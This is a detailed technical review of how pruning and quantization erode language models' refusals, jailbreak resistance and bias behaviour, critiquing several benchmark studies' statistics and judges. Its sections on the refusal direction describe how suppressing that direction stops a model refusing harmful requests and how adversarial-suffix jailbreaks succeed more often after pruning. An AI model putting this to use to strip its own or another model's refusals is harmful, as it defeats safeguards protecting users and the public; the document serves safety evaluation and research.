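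They also didn't check whether the Align models refuse more harmless requests. Dhoka and colleagues measured refusals of both unsafe and harmless requests after removing whole layers from small models and retraining them, a process that changes the weights far more than calibration does. The dense Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe requests and 51% of harmless ones. Retraining the pruned model on a mixture that included safety examples roughly restored both rates. When the mixture had no safety examples, the retrained model refused 50% of unsafe requests and only 6% of harmless ones. If calibration on refusals works in a similar way, it could preserve refusals of harmless requests as well as unsafe ones.

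### How to find the refusal direction

The refusal direction is the difference between two averages of a model's activations at one layer and one token position:

r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

Here μ_harmful is the average over harmful requests and μ_harmless is the average over harmless ones. Suppose a toy model has only two numbers per token, and the average is (3, 1) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is (2, 0), so only the first number separates the two kinds of request.

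Chhabra and Khalili computed the averages from 128 harmful requests, taken from four public collections, and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca. This gave a separate difference for each layer and each token of the chat format after the request, more than a hundred candidates. Using another 32 requests of each kind, they chose the candidate with the strongest effect on refusal, excluding any that greatly changed answers to harmless requests. They repeated the whole search for every compressed version.

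Experimenters used two tests to check whether a direction controls refusal or merely accompanies it. To test whether the direction is necessary, they suppressed it and checked whether the model stopped refusing harmful requests. To test whether it is sufficient, they strengthened it and checked whether the model started refusing harmless requests. Both tests succeeded in every compressed version of both models, even the magnitude-pruned Llama-2, despite its high failure rates.

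The same 32 requests were used to choose the direction and to test it, so the effects probably look somewhat larger than they would on new requests. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) reports that suppressing the refusal direction in one dense model cut its refusals on 64 held-out harmful requests from 93.8% to 6.3%. The paper warns against concluding that all refusal depends on one dimension.

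Redundancy may explain why the direction survives such heavy pruning. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) reports that in four dense models, 28% to 48% of the components that contribute to the direction can reproduce at least 88% of its effect. Elluru and colleagues similarly found that in LLaVA, pruning the 30 components that seemed most important for refusal reduced refusals no more than pruning random ones. But unstructured pruning thins out every component instead of removing some entirely, so these results make the direction's survival plausible but don't fully explain it.

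### Whether the moved direction explains the losses

Chhabra and Khalili measured the cosine similarity between each new direction and the dense model's direction. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular. It was at least 0.99 after quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, here 8 instead of 16. It was lower after pruning, sometimes far lower. They concluded that this shift in direction explains why pruned models are less safe than quantized ones.

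The table sets each shift beside the rise in the attack success rate with adversarial suffixes, in percentage points.

| Pruned version | Cosine similarity to dense | Layer, dense → pruned | Rise with suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Wanda, Align | 0.351 | 14 → 12 | +4 |
| Llama-2, Wanda, Alpaca | 0.539 | 14 → 14 | +15 |
| Llama-2, Magnitude | 0.337 | 14 → 12 | +26 |
| Llama-3, Wanda, Align | 0.732 | 12 → 13 | +3 |
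| Llama-3, Wanda, Alpaca | 0.902 | 12 → 12 | +12 |

A larger shift did not consistently go with a larger loss of safety, which is evidence against the shift causing the loss. In both models, Align moved the direction further than Alpaca did but preserved safety better. Magnitude pruning had both the largest shift and the largest loss, but its shift was too close to Align's to account for the difference in safety. Its similarity was 0.337, compared with 0.351 for Align, while its attack success rate was 22 points higher with suffixes and 43 points higher on plain requests.

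The comparison with quantization doesn't show that the explanation is right. Chhabra and Khalili attacked only the versions whose refusal direction had changed, so they didn't attack the quantized ones, and they relied on earlier benchmarks for the claim that quantized models stay safe. Even if that claim is right, rounding weights to 8 bits changes a model much less than deleting half of them. A quantized model could keep both its refusal direction and its safety because little in the model has changed overall.

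The similarities may not even measure how far pruning turned the direction. The search can settle on a different layer or token in the pruned model, and then the cosine compares directions from two different places. In Llama-2, the dense direction comes from layer 14, at the last token before the answer. All three pruned versions have theirs four tokens earlier, and two of them also moved to layer 12. Those two have the lowest similarities. The highest similarity belongs to the Alpaca version of Llama-3, whose layer and token stayed the same. (For the Align version of Llama-3, the paper gives a starting token that contradicts its other entries for the same dense model.)

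So a low cosine may mean only that a different candidate scored slightly higher in the search, which could easily happen with 32 requests of each kind. Comparing the dense Llama-2's own candidates at the two places would be a simple way to check. If their similarity is also about 0.35, then pruning didn't rotate the direction. Chhabra and Khalili don't report this comparison, or one between the dense and pruned directions at the same place.

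A second missing baseline is how much pruning rotates directions unrelated to refusal. Elluru and colleagues matched internal features of dense and pruned vision encoders, the parts of a model that process images, on questions about colour and size. In LLaVA-v1.5-7B, the matched features had an average cosine similarity of 0.47 after Wanda removed half the weights, while accuracy on one test of reading text in images fell from 47.9% to 42.0%. Heavy pruning can thus rotate many internal directions without ruining the abilities that depend on them, presumably because later layers can still use the altered inputs.

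Comparing refusal directions between pruned models would also help. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) compared a direction that governs when a reasoning model stops thinking, and found high similarity between differently pruned versions of a DeepSeek model. The Align and magnitude versions of Llama-2 would suit the same comparison because their refusal directions come from the same layer and token. If the two directions were nearly identical, something else would have to explain the large difference in safety between these versions.

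The strength of the refusal signal is one possible explanation. Cosine similarity measures only the angle between two directions, not how far a harmful request pushes the activations along them. A pruned model could have the correct refusal direction and still comply if an adversarial suffix kept the activations from moving far enough along it. Chhabra and Khalili don't report this distance.

### A repair that strengthens the original direction

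Chhabra and Khalili describe a method called Artificially Inducing Refusal Direction (AIRD) in *When Compression Breaks Safety, Interpretability Reveals The Fix*, which they presented at a workshop in July 2025. AIRD takes the refusal direction of the dense model and edits the weights of one layer in the pruned model to somewhat strengthen the layer's output along this direction. The edit takes less than ten seconds and needs no retraining.

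They report the gains as relative changes, of up to 41%. Multiplying these by the attack success rates before the repair gives the absolute rates for Llama-2, rounded to whole requests out of 100:

| Version of Llama-2 | Plain, before | Plain, after | Suffix, before | Suffix, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, Align | 17% | 10% | 13% | 11% |
| Wanda, Alpaca | 17% | 14% | 24% | 14% |
| Magnitude | 60% | 48% | 35% | 30% |
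| Dense, for comparison | 16% | – | 9% | – |

The repair worked best for the Alpaca version under suffix attacks, where it recovered 10 of the 15 points lost to pruning. For magnitude pruning it recovered only 5 of 26 points, and under altered sampling without the chat format the rate rose from 49.6% to 50.8%. A relative gain of 41% corresponded to 7 requests in one case and 10 in another.

The reductions in compliance reported for Llama-3 don't correspond to whole numbers of requests. With Align, the dense and pruned models each complied with 1 plain request in 100, but the paper reports a reduction of 18.4%, which would leave 0.82 of a request. That figure would fit the fall from 7.6% to 6.2% in the test with altered sampling and no chat format, so perhaps some columns were mixed up. The 33.3% reduction reported for the Alpaca version, from 4 requests, would leave about 2.67.

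AIRD doesn't return the refusal direction to its original position. When Chhabra and Khalili searched the repaired models again, they found directions with a similarity of at least 0.991 to those of the unrepaired pruned models. The repair made attacks succeed less often but left in place the shift that was supposed to have caused the damage. Perhaps strengthening the old direction adds to the model's tendency to refuse, whether or not the direction has moved. Applying the same edit to the dense model would test this. The repaired Align version already refused more plain requests than the dense model did, which hints that the edit increases refusal in general.

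Such a push could also make a model refuse harmless requests. Chhabra and Khalili didn't test for this, though they found that accuracy on the five standard tests changed by at most 2 points.

The repair also reduces sparsity, because the edit turns the zeros in two of the layer's matrices back into nonzero values. Going by the dimensions of Llama-2 7B, overall sparsity across the pruned matrices falls from 50% to about 49.5%. This adds little storage, but the edited matrices no longer benefit from routines that skip zeros.

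## Jailbreak and trust benchmarks across pruning methods

Benchmark studies run many compressed models through the same tests, so they could show whether the losses that Chhabra and Khalili found in two Llama models are typical. But most don't test whether a model refuses harmful requests. The main exception is *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), which found that removing half the weights reduced refusals of plain harmful requests in every model tested, while quantization changed them little. The jailbreak scores look better for pruned Llama, but they contain apparent errors and come from an unreliable judge.

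### The UNICOMP experiment

Von Rad and colleagues compressed the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They pruned half of each model's weights with Wanda and with SparseGPT, in either the unstructured or the 2:4 pattern. They also quantized both models with AWQ and GPTQ, which store each weight with 4 bits, and with SmoothQuant, which uses 8 bits for weights and activations. A few smaller models came from distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one.

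The safety score combines three tests from TrustLLM, a large 2024 collection. The misuse test measures how many plain harmful requests a model refuses. The jailbreak test measures how often it responds safely to 1,300 jailbreak prompts. XSTest checks for over-refusal with 200 prompts, and a higher score counts as better. For each test, von Rad and colleagues divide the compressed model's score by the dense model's, then average the three ratios, so a score of 100 means no overall change.

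| Version | Llama: misuse | XSTest | Jailbreak | Safety score | Qwen: misuse | XSTest | Jailbreak | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 86.97 | 57.0 | 86.97 | 100 | 90.97 | 54.0 | 86.97 | 100 |
| Wanda, 50% | 77.85 | 61.5 | 90.97 | 100.67 | 85.86 | 51.5 | 35.00 | 76.67 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 59.54 | 65.0 | 90.97 | 95.70 | 83.82 | 44.0 | 81.94 | 89.28 |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 80.07 | 63.0 | 87.14 | 100.93 | 81.94 | 56.5 | 35.00 | 78.32 |
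| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 68.31 | 65.0 | 90.97 | 99.06 | 79.39 | 51.5 | 81.94 | 92.29 |
| AWQ | 87.14 | 59.5 | 77.85 | 98.03 | 89.35 | 49.5 | 77.85 | 93.13 |
| GPTQ | 88.67 | 62.0 | 37.00 | 84.42 | 87.90 | 51.5 | 59.54 | 86.82 |
| SmoothQuant | 87.31 | 56.5 | 92.36 | 101.90 | 89.61 | 53.5 | 79.50 | 96.33 |

### Refusals of plain requests

Misuse refusals fell by 5 to 27 points in all eight pruned versions. In the quantized versions, the changes ranged from −3.1 to +1.7 points.

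The paper gives no confidence intervals for these scores. It lists 700 misuse prompts, but some of the scores, such as 86.97%, don't correspond to a whole number of prompts out of 700. All 19 misuse scores, including those of the distilled models, correspond to a whole number out of 1,174, so that is probably the real number of prompts. If so, the smallest of the eight declines, for Qwen with unstructured Wanda, was from 1,068 refusals to 1,008. Even if the dense and pruned models never failed on the same request, McNemar's test would give a p-value below 0.001 for this decline, so chance is a poor explanation for any of the eight.

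2:4 pruning reduced refusals more than unstructured pruning in all four comparisons, although both remove half the weights. Llama's refusal rate was 18 points lower with 2:4 than with unstructured pruning when using Wanda, and 12 points lower when using SparseGPT. For Qwen the gaps were only 2 and 3 points, which could be due to chance. The effect on ability was similar. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 76.8% to 19.5% with unstructured Wanda and to 4.4% with 2:4 Wanda. Safety results for unstructured pruning may therefore overstate the safety of models pruned with 2:4, the pattern that current GPUs can accelerate.

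The judge, a small classifier, labeled each answer as either a safe refusal or harmful. It had no label for incoherent answers, so some of the apparent compliance may be nonsense, especially in the 2:4 versions of Llama. Von Rad and colleagues checked 13 misuse answers by hand and found that the judge had labeled all of them correctly, but with so few answers, its true error rate could still be around 20%.

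Choosing different calibration data might reduce the damage from pruning. Wanda and SparseGPT both used C4 by default. When von Rad and colleagues calibrated SparseGPT on reasoning problems instead, Llama's GSM8K accuracy after unstructured pruning was 55.0%, up from 36.9% with C4. They tested these versions only on knowledge and reasoning, so it is unknown whether the change in calibration data also affected refusal.

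### Why the safety score barely moved

Llama with 2:4 Wanda refused 59.54% of misuse requests, down from 86.97%, yet its safety score was 95.70. The score is the average of three ratios:

- misuse: 59.54 / 86.97 = 0.685
- XSTest: 65.0 / 57.0 = 1.140
- jailbreak: 90.97 / 86.97 = 1.046

A model that refuses less of everything will lose points on the misuse test and gain points on XSTest. That may be what happened to Llama, since its XSTest score rose in all four pruned versions. In the average, the gain on harmless requests partly cancels the loss on harmful ones. (With 200 prompts, the margin of error on a single XSTest score is about 7 points, so the gains themselves are uncertain.)

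Von Rad and colleagues used the same average to reach one of their main conclusions, that retained ability doesn't predict retained safety. They ranked 17 compressed models by ability and by safety score, and found a Spearman correlation of −0.04. This measure is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. Repeating the calculation with the misuse ratio in place of the safety score gives 0.83, so compressed models that kept more of their ability generally also kept more of their refusals of plain harmful requests.

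Some of UNICOMP's ability scores were presumably carried over from an older benchmark. Its 42 knowledge scores for the dense, pruned, AWQ and GPTQ versions of Llama-3.1-8B all match, to two decimals, the scores that *LLMCBench* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2024) had published for the earlier Llama-3-8B. The matches include AWQ and GPTQ results that Yang and colleagues obtained at 8 bits but UNICOMP lists as 4-bit. These scores don't account for the correlation, which is 0.86 when the knowledge scores are left out for all models.

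Even so, capability scores, especially on knowledge tests, are not a reliable guide to whether a model will refuse harmful requests. One distilled version of Llama kept 95% of the dense model's knowledge score but refused only 35.6% of misuse requests.

### The jailbreak scores

At face value, pruning left Llama as resistant to jailbreaks as before or slightly more so. Qwen's score fell from 86.97% to 35% after unstructured pruning, but only to 81.94% after 2:4 pruning. It would be surprising if 2:4 pruning did so much less damage here, because it is more restrictive and did more damage than unstructured pruning on the misuse test and nearly every test of ability.

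There is also reason to doubt the scores. The jailbreak column has only 11 distinct values across all 19 models, and seven of these also appear in the misuse column. Dense Llama and dense Qwen both have a jailbreak score of 86.97%, which is also dense Llama's misuse score. Seven of the 11 values are impossible with 1,300 prompts. For example, a model could score 86.92% or 87.00%, but not 86.97%. Dropped prompts could explain the impossible values, but not the repeated ones. A copying error seems more likely, and the paper doesn't show which scores are correct.

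The judge's labels are another source of error. Von Rad and colleagues compared them with their own labels on 100 answers, and the two agreed on 91%. On the 13 jailbreak answers, they agreed on only eight (61.5%). Because this sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 36% to 82%.

Some jailbreak prompts specify an unusual format for the answer, such as Leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits and symbols. The judge mislabelled one Leetspeak refusal as harmful. It also mislabelled harmful answers as safe when they had no punctuation or were wrapped in JSON, a data format.

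### What judge errors do to a small difference

Suppose that a judge labels a safe answer safe with probability a, and a harmful answer safe with probability b. If the true share of safe answers is t, the measured share m is on average

m = b + (a − b) · t

A perfect judge has a = 1 and b = 0, so m equals t. If the judge is wrong on 5 of every 13 answers of each kind, then a = 8/13 and b = 5/13, and a − b is about 0.23. A true difference of 10 points between two models would then appear as 2.3 points.

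Errors at that rate would also keep every score between about 38% and 62%, but 14 of the 19 published jailbreak scores are above that range. Either the judge was more accurate than the small sample suggests, or it made one kind of error more often than the other.

Von Rad and colleagues argue that comparisons between models are less affected, because the same judge scored all of them. This holds if a and b are the same for every model. But pruning can change how a model formats its answers, and the judge's errors depended on the format.

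For example, suppose 80% of answers are safe both before and after pruning, and the judge labels 95% of safe answers as safe. If it also labels 35% of the dense model's harmful answers as safe, the dense model scores 0.95 × 80 + 0.35 × 20 = 83%. If the pruned model leaves out punctuation more often, and the judge therefore labels 60% of its harmful answers as safe, the pruned model scores 88%. This 5-point gain, with no change in safety, is larger than the 4-point gain for three of the four pruned versions of Llama in the table.

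To rule this out, someone would have to label enough answers from each model to estimate both error rates separately. Thirteen answers across all the models are far too few. Larger changes, such as Qwen's fall to 35%, would be hard to attribute to the judge alone, but a copying error could have produced those scores.

### Averages without a refusal test

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, ask how best to obtain a trustworthy small language model. They also use TrustLLM's tests of ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness, but leave out its safety tests, so their results don't cover jailbreaks or refusals of harmful requests.

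The experiment covered Gemma-1.1-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each pruned with Wanda and SparseGPT. Each method produced an unstructured, a 4:8 and a 2:4 version of each model. The 4:8 pattern deletes four of every eight weights, so it has the same sparsity as 2:4 but allows more choice in which weights to delete. The description of the experiment doesn't give the sparsity of the unstructured versions, and the results don't include confidence intervals.

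The table below gives an average without fairness, calculated from the published scores. The published overall score, which is the average of the four areas, follows in brackets.

| Model and method | Dense | Unstructured | 4:8 | 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, SparseGPT | 70.4 (64.0) | 67.8 (60.5) | 67.3 (58.6) | 63.7 (53.9) |
| Gemma, Wanda | 70.4 (64.0) | 67.4 (58.0) | 63.7 (61.4) | 62.6 (56.0) |
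| Llama, SparseGPT | 67.4 (59.5) | 62.2 (57.7) | 61.7 (57.3) | 56.8 (53.8) |
| Llama, Wanda | 67.4 (59.5) | 63.3 (55.4) | 60.3 (56.8) | 49.7 (55.3) |
| Qwen, SparseGPT | 64.1 (55.2) | 62.4 (54.2) | 61.7 (53.9) | 58.6 (51.6) |
| Qwen, Wanda | 64.1 (55.2) | 61.3 (53.2) | 59.5 (53.7) | 59.4 (52.0) |

All 18 pruned versions scored lower overall than their dense models. When fairness is excluded, the unstructured version did best in every row and the 2:4 version did worst.

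The overall score is misleading for Llama pruned with 2:4 Wanda. It fell only 4 points because the fairness score doubled from 36.0 to 72.0. Scores in the other three areas fell by nearly 18 points on average, with ethics dropping from 81.3 to 59.6 and robustness from 71.6 to 47.3.

Part of the fairness test in UNICOMP measures whether a model states a preference when a prompt tries to force it to choose between social groups. Dense Llama always chose and scored 0, while Llama pruned with 2:4 Wanda, which deletes half the weights, scored 44. It's unlikely that pruning made the model fairer. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that the pruned model had become worse at following instructions and was therefore harder to force, in which case the higher score is a side effect of damage to the model.

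The two studies even found opposite changes in fairness. After 2:4 pruning with Wanda, Llama's fairness score doubled in Lin and colleagues' experiment but fell by about 6% in UNICOMP. The studies used different calibration data and combined the fairness tests differently, and either difference could explain the opposite results. An average that depends this much on such an unstable score provides little evidence about the effects of pruning, and none about whether the model would help with a dangerous request.

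### Pruning compared with quantization

*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) is the usual source for the claim that pruning reduces trustworthiness more than quantization does. It tests three models with 13 billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-2 Chat and Vicuna. It compares magnitude pruning, SparseGPT and Wanda, all in the 2:4 pattern, with 8-bit quantization, which nominally gives the same reduction in size. Quantization changed scores by less than 3 points in every area. Pruning lowered them by more than 5 points in at least three areas, though the affected areas mostly differed from model to model.

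The study's tests cover stereotypes, toxicity, privacy, fairness, ethics and three kinds of robustness. Many questions have a fixed set of answers, such as "agree" and "disagree", and the study counts any other response as a refusal, even nonsense. Its "refusal rate" therefore doesn't measure how often a model declines harmful requests. The privacy tests score these refusals as safe, while one of the robustness tests scores them as wrong. The ethics tests include jailbreak prompts, but these try to make the model misjudge an immoral action rather than help with one.

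Yang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in LLMCBench. Their trust score exceeded 95 for the quantization methods and was below 90 for unstructured pruning. However, LLM-Pruner, a structured method, scored 94.09. The score is

trust = 100 · √((R² + T²) / 2)

where R is the share of the dense model's accuracy that remains on AdvGLUE, a test with misleadingly altered text, and T is the share that remains on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. Neither test asks the model to do anything harmful, so 94.09 is not a measure of refusal.

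LLM-Pruner also did the most damage to general ability. Its version of Llama-2 scored 24% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of knowledge, which is no better than guessing. A score based on retained accuracy can stay high for such a model if the dense model was also close to guessing. For example, on QNLI, a language test with two possible answers, dense Llama-2 scored 50.5% and the LLM-Pruner version 49.5%, so the pruned model retained 98% of the dense model's accuracy even though neither could do the task. A similar effect may have raised LLM-Pruner's trust score.

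For refusal, the misuse results in UNICOMP are better evidence than either of these older studies, and they also favour quantization, even though the quantized models were much smaller. The 4-bit versions of Llama took up 5.4 gigabytes, whereas the pruned versions took up 15, as much as the dense model. The advantage of 2:4 pruning was speed, as it raised throughput from about 41,000 tokens per second to more than 71,000, while the quantized versions ran at between 38,000 and 55,000.

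The main possible exception is GPTQ, whose jailbreak score fell to 37% for Llama and 59.5% for Qwen. If those scores are right, a model can refuse plain harmful requests as before and still become much easier to jailbreak. Chhabra and Khalili's suffix attacks on pruned Llama-2 gave a similar result, but UNICOMP's jailbreak data are too doubtful to confirm it.

*No Free Efficiency* (Liu, Sakuma and colleagues, 2026) studies more efficient ways of training models: selecting less data, reusing pretrained models and simplifying reinforcement learning. It adds no evidence on the effects of pruning, for which it cites earlier work, including papers by Hong and colleagues and by Egashira and colleagues.

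### A small dense model or a large pruned one

Someone who needs a model of a certain size can prune a larger one or use a dense model that is already small enough. Hong and colleagues compared dense 7-billion-parameter models with 13-billion-parameter models compressed to about the same size. The small dense models beat the large dense ones by more than 5 points in three or four areas, but did worse on MMLU, ethics and resistance to misleading examples. Pruning usually lowered the large models' scores further, so it was not a reliable way to get a better small model.

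Lin and colleagues compared small dense models only with quantized ones, but their published scores show that the small dense models also average higher than larger pruned models when fairness is excluded. Dense Qwen2.5-3B averages 63.1, while the six pruned versions of Qwen2.5-7B range from 58.6 to 62.4. Dense Llama-3.2-3B averages 69.8, while the pruned versions of Llama-3.1-8B range from 49.7 to 63.3. At 50% sparsity, the larger models would still have more nonzero weights than the small ones. Qwen2.5-3B scores less than a point above the best pruned version of Qwen2.5-7B, which may not be a meaningful difference, and about 4 points above the 2:4 versions.

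None of this shows which option refuses harmful requests more reliably. Von Rad and colleagues tested the abilities of dense Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B but reported safety results only for the larger models. Running the misuse test on those two dense models would allow a direct comparison with the pruned versions of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

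## Toxic and stereotyped output after pruning

Refusal tests measure how a pruned model responds to harmful requests, but a model can also answer an ordinary question with a stereotype or continue an innocent sentence with abuse. Heavy pruning made stereotyped answers more common in several models and made one instruction-tuned model write far more negative text about social groups. Some apparent improvements come from models that can no longer write proper sentences.

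### Questions that the text doesn't answer

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, consists of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. In one, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a taxi with an app. The model is asked who was uncomfortable using the phone and can choose the grandfather, the grandson or "can't be determined". The last option is correct because the story gives no evidence either way. A model that often picks the grandfather in such stories is presumably relying on a stereotype about age.

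Rath and Maliakkal used 12,148 of these ambiguous questions, about age, gender identity, race, religion and socioeconomic status. They pruned the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9b, Mistral-7B v0.3 and Phi-3.5-mini to 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% sparsity. They compared Wanda, magnitude pruning and random pruning, which deletes weights regardless of their importance. Each version answered every question five times, with a little randomness in its choice of words.

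The stereotype score is the share of valid answers that name the stereotyped person:

stereotype score = stereotyped / (stereotyped + opposite + unknown)

A model that always answers "unknown" scores 0, and one that picks at random scores about 0.333. BBQ also has questions whose text contains the answer, but Rath and Maliakkal left these out, so a pruned model that had started answering "unknown" to everything would have got a perfect score.

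### One model out of three

The table gives perplexity and the stereotype score at 50% sparsity. The scores for magnitude and random pruning are averages of the published scores for the five categories.

| Version | Gemma: perplexity | Score | Mistral: perplexity | Score | Phi: perplexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 8.94 | 0.065 | 4.37 | 0.282 | 4.44 | 0.149 |
| Wanda | 13.10 | 0.065 | 4.52 | 0.519 | 5.66 | 0.144 |
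| Magnitude | 54.05 | 0.062 | 6.29 | 0.411 | 37.45 | 0.336 |
| Random | 5.5 million | 0.328 | 97,849 | 0.333 | 48 million | 0.324 |

Wanda raised Mistral's perplexity by only 3.5% but its stereotype score by 84%. The score rose in all five categories and more than doubled for race and religion. Rath and Maliakkal call this the "Smart Pruning Paradox", in which the method that best preserves a model's language ability also increases its bias the most.

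At 50% sparsity, only Mistral fits that description. Wanda barely changed the scores of Gemma and Phi. Magnitude pruning, a cruder method, did more harm to Phi, more than doubling its score. If Wanda generally deleted the weights needed for caution, as Rath and Maliakkal suggest, Gemma and Phi should also have become more biased at 50%.

Mistral's score of 0.519 at 50% sparsity is too high for random guessing. The dense Mistral answered "unknown" 60.5% of the time and named the stereotyped person about 2.5 times as often as the other person. According to Rath and Maliakkal, the rate of "unknown" answers fell steadily as sparsity increased, reaching 26.5% at 70%. The rate at 50% was therefore at least 26.5%, which leaves at most 21.6% of answers for the other person. So the pruned model still named the stereotyped person at least 2.4 times as often as the other. Its bias when it named someone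 may not have increased, but it named someone much more often than the dense model did.

The paper divides 83.7% by 3.5% to get a 24-fold disparity, but this number depends on how the change is expressed. The share of answers that avoided the stereotype fell by 33%, from 0.718 to 0.481, which would make the disparity about 9-fold. The paper also reports that 141 of 180 comparisons between dense and pruned models were statistically significant. That count includes falls in the score as well as rises, and a third of the comparisons involve random pruning, which ruined the models.

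In *Debias-SparseGPT*, Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including the same versions of Mistral and Gemma. They deleted one weight in every four (the 1:4 pattern, or 25% sparsity) and measured how often each model correctly chose "unknown". After pruning with Wanda, this rate fell on BBQ in eight of the nine models, and the average across all nine fell by 6 points. Mistral dropped from 71.7% to 62.9% and Gemma from 90.8% to 82.8%, so Gemma was hardly more robust here. The calibration data may be one reason the two studies differ. Proskurina and colleagues used pairs of stereotyped sentences, while Rath and Maliakkal used C4.

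For three of these models, Proskurina and colleagues also report magnitude pruning, which allows another test of the paradox. They used a second collection of unanswerable questions, UnQover, as well as BBQ:

| Model | BBQ: dense | Magnitude | Wanda | UnQover: dense | Magnitude | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.4% | 69.1% | 68.2% | 30.1% | 17.9% | 42.0% |
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 41.6% | 35.5% | 37.8% | 17.4% | 12.2% | 20.6% |
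| Qwen-2.5-7B | 86.3% | 85.5% | 87.5% | 73.2% | 51.4% | 61.5% |

At this lower sparsity, Wanda was generally safer than magnitude pruning. It did better in five of the six comparisons and was less than a point behind in the sixth. Pruning itself didn't always have the same effect on the two tests. After pruning with Wanda, Llama chose "unknown" less often than before on BBQ but more often on UnQover.

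### Guessing at 70% sparsity

Rath and Maliakkal also tracked individual questions. They called a question unbiased if the dense model never gave the stereotyped answer in five attempts, and newly biased if the pruned model gave it at least once. These are the shares of unbiased questions that became biased after pruning with Wanda:

| Model | 10% sparsity | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
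| Gemma-2-9b | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 58.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.8% | 6.7% | 41.1% | 55.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.1% | 6.0% | 7.9% | 47.8% |

A model that had merely started guessing would produce figures similar to the alarming ones for 70%. If it guessed afresh each time, it would give the stereotyped answer at least once in five attempts on 1 − (2/3)⁵ = 87% of the questions. If it made one guess per question and repeated it, the share would be 33%. With only a little randomness in the answers, the share would probably fall between the two.

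The overall answers also look much like guessing. At 70% sparsity, Gemma named the stereotyped person in 33.2% of its answers, chose "unknown" in 33.7%, and named the other person in 33.1%. Mistral and Phi still leaned slightly towards the stereotype, at 40.5% and 38.1%. Mistral's score was lower at 70% sparsity than at 50%, probably because heavier damage had made its choices more random.

Guessing is easy to miss here because the models only had to produce a letter. After Wanda pruning to 70%, 1.5% of Phi's answers were unreadable, so the model could still follow the format of a multiple-choice question. When an answer had no clear choice, the automatic reader accepted the first valid letter it found, which could make some broken text look like a deliberate answer.

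The count of newly biased questions, like safety erosion, includes only changes for the worse. At 50% sparsity, Phi gave newly biased answers to about 800 questions, yet its overall stereotype score fell slightly, so it must have improved on others. Rath and Maliakkal contrast their figures for 70% sparsity with a quantization study in which up to 21% of responses changed between biased and unbiased, and conclude that pruning poses a categorically greater risk. But this compares extreme pruning with ordinary quantization. At 30% sparsity, fewer than 7% of the initially unbiased questions became biased in any of their models.

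### Toxic text and stereotyped choices

In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) distinguished toxic or demeaning text that a model writes from stereotyped choices it makes between given answers, two harms that a single bias score can mix up. They found that pruning could reduce toxic or demeaning text while leaving stereotyping unchanged or making it worse.

The experiment covered Llama-2 and Tülu-2, each at 7 and 13 billion parameters. Llama-2 here is the pretrained model, not the Chat version, so it had no safety training. Tülu-2 is Llama-2 after supervised fine-tuning on 326,000 instructions with responses, which taught it to act as an assistant. It hadn't gone through the RLHF for safety that Llama-2 Chat received.

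Xu and colleagues measured toxicity by giving the models 6,016 prompts from ToxiGen, a collection designed to draw out hate speech about 13 groups. They used an OpenAI classifier to assess the continuations. They measured negative text more broadly with 10,000 prompts that mention people of different ages, religions, nationalities and so on, and a classifier that detects disrespect towards these people. The table gives results for the 13-billion-parameter models. The figures for negative text are plain averages of the twelve published categories.

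| Version | Llama-2: toxic | Llama-2: negative | Tülu-2: toxic | Tülu-2: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 9.4% | 25.1% | 0.14% | 3.0% |
| Magnitude, 50% | 7.2% | 16.4% | 0.13% | 7.9% |
| Magnitude, 60% | 3.3% | 0.4% | 0.39% | 17.6% |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 11.7% | 23.5% | 0.08% | 4.0% |
| SparseGPT, 60% | 11.0% | 19.9% | 0.24% | 8.0% |
| Wanda, 50% | 10.2% | 23.5% | 0.08% | 4.6% |
| Wanda, 60% | 11.2% | 18.6% | 0.47% | 9.9% |
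| Wanda, 2:4 | 9.8% | 17.6% | 0.39% | 17.0% |

Heavy pruning made the raw model, Llama-2, write less negative text and the fine-tuned model, Tülu-2, write more. Before pruning, Tülu-2 produced only an eighth as much negative text as Llama-2, but after both were pruned with 2:4 Wanda, it produced almost as much. This suggests that pruning undid some of the effect of fine-tuning. The increase in Tülu-2 is more relevant to anyone deploying an assistant, but the main conclusion of *Beyond Perplexity*, that compression may reduce toxic generation, rests mostly on results from Llama-2.

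Even for Llama-2, the toxicity results depend on the pruning method. From 10% to 60% sparsity, the toxicity rate rose from 8.4% to 11.2% with Wanda and from 8.1% to 11.0% with SparseGPT, but fell from 7.7% to 3.3% with magnitude pruning. These comparisons leave out the dense model because its rate of 9.4% may be too high. All three quantized versions scored between 7.3% and 7.7%, and the four versions with 10% of their weights removed scored between 7.6% and 8.4%. Such small changes to the weights seem unlikely to have removed a tenth to a fifth of the toxic output.

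Pruning affected stereotyped choices differently from toxic output. On BBQ questions that have an answer, the accuracy of both Llama-2 and Tülu-2 dropped sharply as sparsity rose, and the share of stereotyped choices increased. On ambiguous questions, where the correct answer is "unknown", pruning could do little further damage because the dense models already did worse than guessing. Llama-2 13B answered correctly only 17.4% of the time and Tülu-2 13B only 20.6%. Before pruning, fine-tuning had nearly eliminated toxic text from Tülu-2 but had not taught it to avoid stereotypes.

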